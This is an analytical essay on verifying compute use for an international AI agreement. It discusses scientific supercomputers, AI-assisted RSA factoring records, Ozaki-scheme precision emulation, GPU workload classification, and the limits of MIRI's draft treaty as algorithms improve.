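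Before Frontier arrived, Oak Ridge prepared eight scientific programs for it, none of them language models. Seven simulate galaxies, turbulence, fluids seeping through rock, magnetic materials, biological molecules, atomic nuclei and plasmas, and the eighth compares large numbers of genomes. Climate scientists have since used Frontier to run a model that divides the world's atmosphere into boxes about 3 km wide.

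### A trillion parameters for ten steps

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) tested how well Frontier could train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion parameters. The standard training software was written for Nvidia chips, so the team first used an automatic tool to convert it for Frontier's AMD chips. They worked around parts that would not build and got AMD's help with some of the supporting libraries.

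The team then had to fit the model into memory. Training a trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory. Each MI250X contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and the paper counts each processor as a GPU. The team divided the model's layers into 64 consecutive stages and split each stage among the eight GPUs of one node, so a single copy of the model occupied 512 GPUs.

The chips reached 38% of their top speed on the smallest model, 36% on the middle one and 32% on the largest. The team also ran several copies of the trillion-parameter model side by side, on up to 3,072 GPUs, or about 4% of Frontier. When they increased the data in proportion to the number of GPUs, each GPU worked as fast as before.

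They ran the trillion-parameter model for ten steps to measure its speed. This did not produce a usable model, and was not meant to. At the batch size the paper lists, ten steps cover about 33 million tokens, less than two millionths of the 20 trillion in the paper's example of a full training run.

The paper's figures also show how long a full run would take. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

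6 × 10¹² parameters × 20 × 10¹² tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

At the measured speed, 3,072 GPUs would need about 20 years to train the model, and the whole of Frontier would need about ten months. Even ten months is optimistic, because GPUs work best with at least one text sample each, and giving one to every GPU in Frontier would mean processing a batch of 154 million tokens before each adjustment to the model. The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of for an openly released model was 16 million tokens, and they warned that a model may stop learning properly when batches are very large.

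So in 2023 Frontier could in principle have trained a very large model, but nobody had done it. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's public scientific supercomputer. By the same formula, the run took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. The Swiss weather service runs its forecasts on another part of Alps.

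Fast links between chips are one of the better hardware markers suggesting that a cluster was built for training, but scientific supercomputers make this marker less reliable because atmosphere models need fast links too. Each chip handles one patch of the atmosphere, and at every time step it has to exchange temperatures and winds with the chips that handle neighbouring patches. An inspector who finds tightly connected accelerators can therefore more or less rule out a chatbot service, but can't rule out weather forecasting.

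### El Capitan and its smaller sibling

In January 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California dedicated El Capitan, which had overtaken Frontier as the world's fastest supercomputer. The Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* gives its measured speed as 1.742 billion billion operations per second. El Capitan's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied largely on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work.

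According to LLNL (2024), scientists will also use El Capitan in developing two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, and will use the same machine to run AI assistants trained on classified data. Sandia News reports that El Capitan's accelerators are AMD MI300As.

Tuolumne, a smaller computer for unclassified research, is in the same building. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) describes it as similar in design to El Capitan. An engineer who examined a node from each would have trouble telling which computer was used for warhead work. Examining the programs might not help either, because the physics of very hot, dense matter is much the same in a star and in a warhead. The two computers differ mostly in who may log in and what data they may bring.

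### Breaking codes on idle chips

An inspector might find different programs for warhead and weather simulations, but harmless and harmful code-breaking can use exactly the same program.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on a number *N* made by multiplying two large secret primes:

*N* = *p* × *q*

*N* is part of the owner's public key, so anyone may know it. Anyone who finds its prime factors, *p* and *q*, can work out the private key and use it to read messages meant for the owner or sign documents in the owner's name. Multiplying two primes is easy, but factoring a large *N* to recover them takes so much computation that the system is safe in practice.

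In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge, with cash prizes, according to Scientific American. The numbers protect no secrets, so factoring one harms nobody, and it shows how large a key needs to be. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) describes the factoring of an 829-bit number, a record that stood until this year. The work took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year), spread over a few months on tens of thousands of machines with ordinary central processors.

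The factoring record fell twice in September 2026. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced on 3 September that he had factored an 862-bit number with help from GPUs and AI agents. He estimated that it took 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $400,000 at market prices, on otherwise idle capacity.

On 19 September, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number. He reports the result in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), a web page that gives little besides the number and its two factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that Weis works at Anthropic and used idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at about 30 GPU-years in ten days, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

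An 896-bit number fits in 112 bytes, about the size of a short text message. If Weis had replaced the challenge number with someone's public key of the same length, the chips, program, electricity use and running time would have been practically the same, but the result would have been a stolen private key. Instruments outside the building could not have distinguished the two jobs. Even an inspector with full access to the program could not have done so without seeing the input and knowing whose number it was.

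The danger of breaking a key also depends on who still trusts it. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes recovering 512-bit keys on a desktop computer. The keys had belonged to a Canadian company that vouched for the identity of websites, and the Netscape browser trusted them from 1999 to 2002. In 1999, anyone with one of the private keys could have made a fake bank website look genuine. By 2026 the company was long gone, and McPherrin broke its keys as a hobby.

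The records do not endanger most present-day encryption. McPherrin notes that the web dropped 1024-bit keys over a decade ago and now uses at least 2048 bits. By the usual formula for how the work grows with key size, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit number, and a 2048-bit key is tens of billions of times as hard. Old 1024-bit keys are the main concern. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge their signatures. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked a 2048-bit key, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it.

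The 2020 factoring record was set on central processors. AI agents helped adapt existing software to GPUs, and within weeks a chip bought for AI was also the best tool for record factoring. Any classification of chips by what they are good for therefore depends partly on what software people have written for them, and AI agents are making that software much easier to write.

### Long numbers and short numbers

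Scientific and AI programs differ in how precisely they calculate. Simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, because a small rounding error can grow over millions of time steps. AI programs use 16, 8 or even 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but a neural network combines so many of them that most of the errors average out.

Manufacturers have begun to design their chips accordingly. The table gives top speeds for multiplying tables of numbers, in trillions of operations per second.

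| Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit speed divided by 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 96 | 383 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.4 | about 2,500 | about 1,800 |

*Ozaki 2.5* (2026) gives the figure of 1.4 for the GB300, a recent data-centre chip. In that chip, Nvidia gave up nearly all of the H100's 64-bit speed to make room for more arithmetic on shorter numbers. On paper, the last column looks like a useful way to tell a chip for simulation from a chip for AI.

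Frontier shows one problem with using fast 64-bit arithmetic to identify scientific machines. Its MI250X is the most "scientific" chip in the table, but it also trains language models. Fast 64-bit arithmetic shows that the designer had scientists in mind, but the same chip can also be fast at arithmetic on shorter numbers. El Capitan would also count as a scientific machine by this marker, and it is one, but its main job is simulating nuclear weapons.

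The other problem is that software can rebuild long numbers from short ones.

### How to rebuild a long number

The method is called the Ozaki scheme, after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It works much like long multiplication at school. Suppose a calculator can multiply only two-digit numbers, and someone needs 4,721 × 3,856. They can cut each number in half, into 47 and 21 and into 38 and 56, and multiply the pieces:

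47 × 38 = 1,786 (counts ten thousands)

47 × 56 + 21 × 38 = 3,430 (counts hundreds)

21 × 56 = 1,176 (counts ones)

Adding these with the right number of zeros gives the exact answer, 17,860,000 + 343,000 + 1,176 = 18,204,176, and the calculator never handled a four-digit input.

A chip does the same with whole tables of numbers:

1. It rescales the numbers in each row of the first table and each column of the second, so that their digits line up.
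2. It cuts every number into slices, each short enough for the low-precision units to multiply and add up without rounding.
3. It multiplies each table of slices from the first input by each table of slices from the second. This is the bulk of the work, and it is what AI chips do fastest.
4. It shifts the partial results to their proper places and adds them in higher precision.

The tables become A = A₁ + A₂ + … and B = B₁ + B₂ + …, and the product AB is the sum of all the AᵢBⱼ. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so slices of seven digits would split each table into eight. That makes 64 multiplications, or 36 if the program skips the ones too small to affect the answer.

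A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, needs only about fifteen. It uses remainders instead of slices. To calculate 23 × 34, for example, one can find the remainders when the answer is divided by 9, 10 and 11. These are 8, 2 and 1, and 782 is the only whole number below 990 that leaves all three. Each remainder can be calculated using very small numbers, and adding another divisor considerably extends the range of answers the method can handle.

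In April 2025, Ozaki and two colleagues published measured speeds for the newer version. The RTX 4090, a gaming card with deliberately weak 64-bit arithmetic, manages about 1.3 trillion operations per second on its own 64-bit units. Software alone raised that to between 7.4 and 9.8 trillion, making the card six or seven times faster. A GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a central processor, reached between 57 and 80 trillion, compared with a rated 67 trillion for its 64-bit units.

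Researchers have since moved to even shorter numbers. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) rebuilt 64-bit multiplication from 8-bit operations on an RTX 5060 Ti, a cheaper gaming card, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit units. For the GB300, *Ozaki 2.5* projects a ceiling of 135 trillion operations per second, nearly a hundred times the speed of the chip's own 64-bit units. That figure is modeled, not measured, so real programs will probably run slower.

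The Ozaki scheme speeds up only the multiplication of large tables. This is most of the work in some areas, such as certain methods in quantum chemistry. But a weather model spends much of its time fetching values from memory and combining each box with its few neighbours, which the scheme does little to speed up. Many scientists would therefore still prefer an MI250X to a GB300.

Even so, weak 64-bit arithmetic is now less of a sign of AI, because a laboratory that owns GB300s can plausibly say it bought them for chemistry. A rule that measured only a chip's own 64-bit speed, as the American formula of 2006 did, would also count only about 1% of the performance a GB300 might give a weapons designer whose work suits the scheme.

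Conversely, an agreement could ask for scientific chips without fast arithmetic on short numbers. Such a chip could still train a model by treating short numbers as long ones, but only at its 64-bit speed. The MI250X would run at a quarter of its present speed, and the H100 at about a fifteenth. A fifteenfold slowdown would be of some use to a verifier. But scientists would have to accept a chip that was useless for the Ozaki scheme and poor for their own AI work, and someone would have to manufacture it for a small market.

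### Reading a machine while it runs

How a supercomputer runs might show what it is used for, even if its hardware does not. Operators already collect a lot of data on how their machines run, mainly to find wasted capacity. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) released monitoring logs from an MIT research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used part of those logs to test whether software could recognise a job from its readings.

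The MIT team ran 3,430 jobs, each training one of 26 kinds of neural network, and labelled them by hand. Some of the kinds were close variants of one another. Seven measurements described each GPU: how busy its processor and memory were, how much memory was free and how much was in use, the temperatures of the chip and its memory, and the power it drew. The software had to identify the kind of network from about a minute of these measurements, taken nine times a second.

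The best method was fairly simple. It reduced each minute to 28 numbers describing how the seven readings varied together, then combined the predictions of many decision trees. It identified the right network 93% of the time for minutes from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time for the first minute, probably because most jobs start by loading data and look alike at that stage.

That result is impressive for such coarse instruments, but it may slightly overstate how well the software performs. The team divided more than 17,000 recordings, each from a single GPU, into training and test sets. Many jobs used several GPUs, so some test recordings may have come from jobs that were also in the training set.

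The experiment also did not test whether AI jobs can be distinguished from other jobs, which is the first thing a treaty inspector would ask. Tang and colleagues planned to add other scientific programs later. Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe is better evidence on this point, though it measured a single GPU, while the MIT data came from a working cluster.

In both experiments, the people running the jobs had no reason to disguise them, and at MIT the readings came from the cluster's own monitoring system. A state that wanted to hide a training run would control that system and could alter the readings. If inspectors brought their own sensors, the state could still change the job itself. It might mix in useless calculations, vary the power draw, or pause at odd moments to make training look like a simulation. This would waste some of the chips' time, but nobody knows how much, and neither experiment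 measured it.

A large training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can check thousands of separate minutes instead of one. If the software made mistakes at random, a few dozen checks would be enough for a reliable answer. But a disguise that works in one minute will probably work in the next, so repeated checks help much less against deliberate deception than against random errors.

False alarms are a burden even when everyone is honest. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 permitted jobs a week and the software wrongly flags 3% of them. Inspectors would have to investigate 30 innocent jobs every week, some classified or commercially secret. Monitoring seems most useful when a laboratory has agreed to answer questions and inspectors need to decide which jobs to ask about.

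### A supercomputer under inspection

Machines like Frontier are normally used for innocent purposes, and their existence is no secret. Few organisations own anything similar, so an undeclared one would be suspicious, as an unexpected Cray would have been in 1987. But knowing that a machine exists tells an observer almost nothing about what its users are doing this week.

The number of steps from computing to harm varies more here than in any earlier case. Weapons simulations and language models are many steps away from causing harm, but a thief who has recorded encrypted messages can read them almost as soon as the chips find the two primes behind the encryption key.

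Frontier can switch jobs in minutes because its scheduling software starts the next program in the queue when the last one ends. Preparing a new kind of program used to take much longer. Dash's team, for example, had to translate their training software before they could begin. Such delays gave inspectors some warning, but the factoring records suggest that AI agents will shorten them.

Changing a supercomputer's job changes nothing physical except power, heat and traffic while the program runs. But scientists who use a public laboratory's machine apply for time with a written proposal, log in under their own names and usually publish their findings. These records make Frontier's use easier to check than that of a private cluster with the same chips. The Cray sold to India was under similar supervision. In both cases, the evidence comes from the people who run the computer and depends on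 their willingness to provide it.

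## A draft treaty that counts chips by the cluster

The speed, memory and precision of a single chip are not reliable signs of what it is doing. Quantity might be a better marker, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed attempt to use quantity this way. It is a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want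 such an agreement.

### What counts as a cluster

The draft regulates any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have a total TPP (the American chip score) of 253,184 and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together on a task over any network.

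The authors say there is no bright line between AI chips and other chips, so they rely on the total instead. Graphics cards count, and so does other hardware that someone could adapt to AI. These are the smallest numbers of some familiar chips that would exceed the limit:

| Chip | Number needed | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | Both |
| H200 | 10 | Memory |
| H20 | 14 | Memory |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 48 | Computing power |

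The draft's memory limit closes a gap in the American export rules, which allowed exports of the H20 because they measured only its computing power. If the draft also measured only computing power, an owner could have 106 H20s before it applied.

Ordinary consumers would stay far below the limit, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues note that keeping a few old games consoles would not put anyone over it. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembled a cluster from loose chips.

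Everyone else would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities. Governments would register the location, type and quantity of the chips in them, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and official approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies could keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to house it in a larger data centre and use it remotely.

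### Limits on training

Owning a registered cluster would be legal. The main prohibitions concern training, which the draft measures by the total number of operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approved methods only; developers submit code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree |
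| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it.

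They chose the size of a cluster to fit these limits. The most computation anyone can do with a given set of chips is

number of chips × speed of each × time

Running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore train a small model, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

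The firmest inference a chip count allows is that a cluster was too small to have done a particular computation. The count can't show what a large cluster has done. The IAEA's significant quantity works in a similar way, since a state with much less plutonium than that is unlikely to be hiding a bomb.

### Checking what the clusters do

The same arithmetic shows why a register would not be enough. At the assumed speed, 100,000 H100s could in principle exceed the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, and an inspector who counted the chips that morning and again that evening would get the same number.

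Article VII of the draft requires continuous checks on how registered clusters are used. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Owners would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some to see whether the results matched. If these checks gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

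An inspector who knows nothing about a chip's program can be sure the chip is not being misused only if it is switched off. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place, and an unbroken seal on a container of plutonium shows that nobody has touched the contents. A seal on a rack of GPUs would show only that the chips were still there, and someone could still be running any program on them over a network.

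The instruments that would help most are not ready. Wasil, Reed and colleagues wrote in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspections could establish the size of a data centre, but would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults and an owner could tamper with them. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years once governments have located them.

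Until then, inspectors could restrict the hardware. One option in the draft is to connect chips with slow cables, which would allow them to run models but not to train large ones. According to the draft, this works "using the algorithms of 2025". It is already less convincing for reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, so the cables would limit pre-training more effectively than training in general.

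The draft also allows lighter inspections at military and intelligence sites, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automatic instruments. Without this concession, the great powers would probably refuse to sign. But inspectors would then have the least access to sites whose owners are practiced at keeping secrets, and some of these sites have supercomputers that could train a forbidden model.

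### The case for scale

Scale is still the best hardware marker among the cases considered here. Many people own a graphics card, but very few own thousands of fast chips joined by fast links in one building. Such a cluster needs a lot of power and money, and it has only a few plausible uses, chiefly training AI, running it for many users, and scientific simulation.

A large cluster is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find almost any data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably most with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For these smaller sites, governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians and help from whistleblowers. Outside researchers could not trace the owners of more than a fifth of frontier AI chips, so the register would begin with a large gap. Governments,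 however, can demand records that researchers cannot.

New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at the factories could tell today's AI chips from phone chips by this memory and their specialised arithmetic units. The paper acknowledges that China is building its own supply chain.

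Suppose that one of ten million GPU owners is a secret developer, and that he is among the thousand who have a large cluster. Knowing that an owner has a large cluster raises the chance that he is the developer from one in ten million to one in a thousand. A thousand sites are few enough to inspect, but an inspector who treated a large cluster as proof would accuse 999 innocent owners, most of whom might be serving chatbots or forecasting the weather. Every supercomputer in the world would exceed the draft's limit.

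The draft avoids one difficulty that defeated analysts of Iraq's aluminium tubes, because nobody would have to prove what a developer intended. Any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would still have to find out that a forbidden run took place, but the case would then be simpler to decide.

### A critical mass that shrinks

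The computation needed for an AI system of a given ability falls as developers find better designs, training methods and data. Engineers can also design a bomb that uses somewhat less plutonium, but publishing a better method does not make a given lump of it more fissile.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 results from 38 sets of test questions. Their formula is

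score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. With all the models on one scale, researchers can compare how much computation developers needed in different years to reach the same *C*.

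If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls sixfold every year, 16 chips can do after two years what took 576 at the start (16 × 6 × 6). The draft's upper limit on training would weaken just as fast. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that had once needed 3.6 × 10²⁵, about twelve times what DeepSeek-V3 used.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. One outside guess, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress.

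Kaplan's figures also show why "algorithms" is a broad term. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came mostly from reinforcement learning, so a limit on pre-training alone would not have covered it.

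*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements verified through computing power. Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less computing than the plan's designers assumed, smaller unwatched clusters may be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that better methods would now reduce this to about 10²⁶.

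At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would need 200 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so they are no threat to the frontier yet. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need a little over three years. The worry is justified for clusters of that size, and it grows each year that the methods improve. The draft says it is uncertain whether anyone could find such clusters.

### What the estimates measure

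The sixfold figure describes how finished models performed on tests of knowledge and skill, not how dangerous they are. It also combines many abilities into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at programming than their overall position predicted, and worse on a test that used images. A rate based on released models also may not apply to a developer with 16 chips.

Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves about a tenth of the computation in a small run but three-quarters in a very large one. One real example is the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

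An experiment on small models points the same way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. The two multiply to a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

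That is much less than sixfold, but the two figures measure different things. Patel and Han studied only pre-training, which leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Their largest runs were also a thousandth the size of the smallest run the draft would monitor. The rate for a 16-chip cluster is probably between 1.9 and six, which is too wide a range to justify a permanent limit.

The size of a single run does not include the computing used in the experiments that came before it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went on serving customers and on experiments that helped find the efficient methods. A developer with 16 chips could not repeat those experiments, but could use the results if someone published or leaked them.

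### Lowering the limits and restricting research

Scher and colleagues expected this problem. They used an earlier estimate of a threefold gain each year and noted that the cluster size that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate. Their first answer is to lower the limits over time. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

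They suggest that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. Halving the limit would offset less than five months of progress at a sixfold yearly gain, and less than eight months at a threefold gain. The table shows how soon the limit would fall to a single chip if it kept pace with progress. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's computing power.

| Yearly gain | 16 chips after two years match | Limit reaches one H100 after | Limit reaches one RTX 4090 after |
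|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 57 chips | 4.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Threefold | 144 chips | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Sixfold | 576 chips | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

Lowering the limit alone would therefore mean inspecting gamers' computers within a few years. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would not be "morally desirable" to try.

Their second answer is to stop the progress itself. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or that improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors are relying on the number of people involved being small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers,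 of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

The draft's ban on research matters more than its place behind the chip rules suggests. If research continued, any fixed limit on chips would eventually be too high, whereas a limit of 16 H100s might remain sensible for a long time if research stopped. The chip limit therefore depends on a ban that inspectors cannot enforce by counting anything. According to the paper, a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed, and a single discovery can be worth years of average progress. The paper attributes a 7.2-fold saving in computing power to the Transformer alone.

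AI has since made the ban harder to enforce. In August 2025, the draft described existing models as not obviously able to speed up AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By December 2026, AI was doing more of the work to improve algorithms, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects this to speed up progress further. Tracking 5,000 people would then miss the research done by AI, and inspectors would also have to check how permitted models were being used, which the draft describes as harder and more intrusive.

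McCandlish also said that Anthropic had recommended since June that regulators apply their rules to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it had earlier supported. Ansari reports a proposal that the European Union raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The two recommendations serve different aims. Regulators have to raise the threshold as the industry grows if they want to single out the few largest models, but lower it as methods improve if they want to catch every model above a certain level of danger. The draft treaty has the second aim, so its limits can only go down while research continues.

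### Training on scattered chips

Scale is a useful marker only if large training runs need large clusters. Chips usually sit together because they must share their corrections to the model after each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, neighbouring H100s can share them in about a third of a second. The draft counts groups of chips as one cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, the exchange would take 45 seconds, and over a good home connection of one gigabit per second it would take almost 19 minutes.

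Researchers have reduced the communication needed between groups of chips by letting each group train on its own for many steps before it shares a compressed summary of its changes. The groups' copies of the model diverge between updates, which wastes some of the computation. Several teams have trained language models over the internet this way, though on a much smaller scale than the leading companies.

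Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better. A machine that only generates answers sends back a few pages of text, which any connection can handle, and occasionally downloads a new version of the model. As developers put more effort into this kind of training, a fast connection between chips becomes less necessary, at least for generating answers.

Scher and colleagues address scattered training partly through their definitions. Chips that work together over a network count as a single cluster wherever they are, so spreading them out would not make a forbidden run legal. The memory limit makes it harder for each small group to hold a large model, since 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with only about 80 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. The draft would also prohibit research into decentralised training, and it would protect and shelter whistleblowers,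 who may be the most likely to expose a project with many participants.

These measures seem adequate against a large run on consumer devices, which would involve a huge number of owners. They are weaker against a government that has a few thousand good chips and controls everyone who works with them. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips such a government needs, and scattered training reduces the need to keep them together, so each makes the other more useful.

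### Seventeen undeclared H100s

University departments, hospitals, small companies and many other organisations could own 17 H100s today for innocent reasons. The treaty would require them to declare the chips, and most would, since a declared cluster could go on doing permitted work. An undeclared cluster would then be more suspicious than it is now, much as plutonium is more alarming in an unknown warehouse than in a fuel plant. A careless start-up might still fail to declare 17 chips, but an undeclared cluster of 10,000 would be very hard to explain, though the owner's failure to declare it would be as much a part of the evidence as the chips themselves.

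Owning the chips is still a long way from causing harm. Seventeen H100s would need nearly two years to reach the draft treaty's limit, which the authors set below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The owner would also need good data and methods, and someone would still have to misuse the resulting model or lose control of it. Someone who already had a copy of a dangerous model could skip nearly all of these steps.

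A cluster of any size can change programs in minutes, but the more chips it has, the sooner it can complete a large run. Inspectors could leave 17 chips unchecked for months without missing such a run, but they would have to watch a site with 100,000 chips all the time.

A forbidden training run leaves no lasting mark on a chip or a cluster. An inspector could, however, check by hand whether a cluster has slow cables, and replacing them across a large site would take time and be hard to hide. Of the measures in the draft, slow cables create the obstacle most like the work of turning a fuel assembly into bomb parts, but they would hold back only training that needs fast connections.
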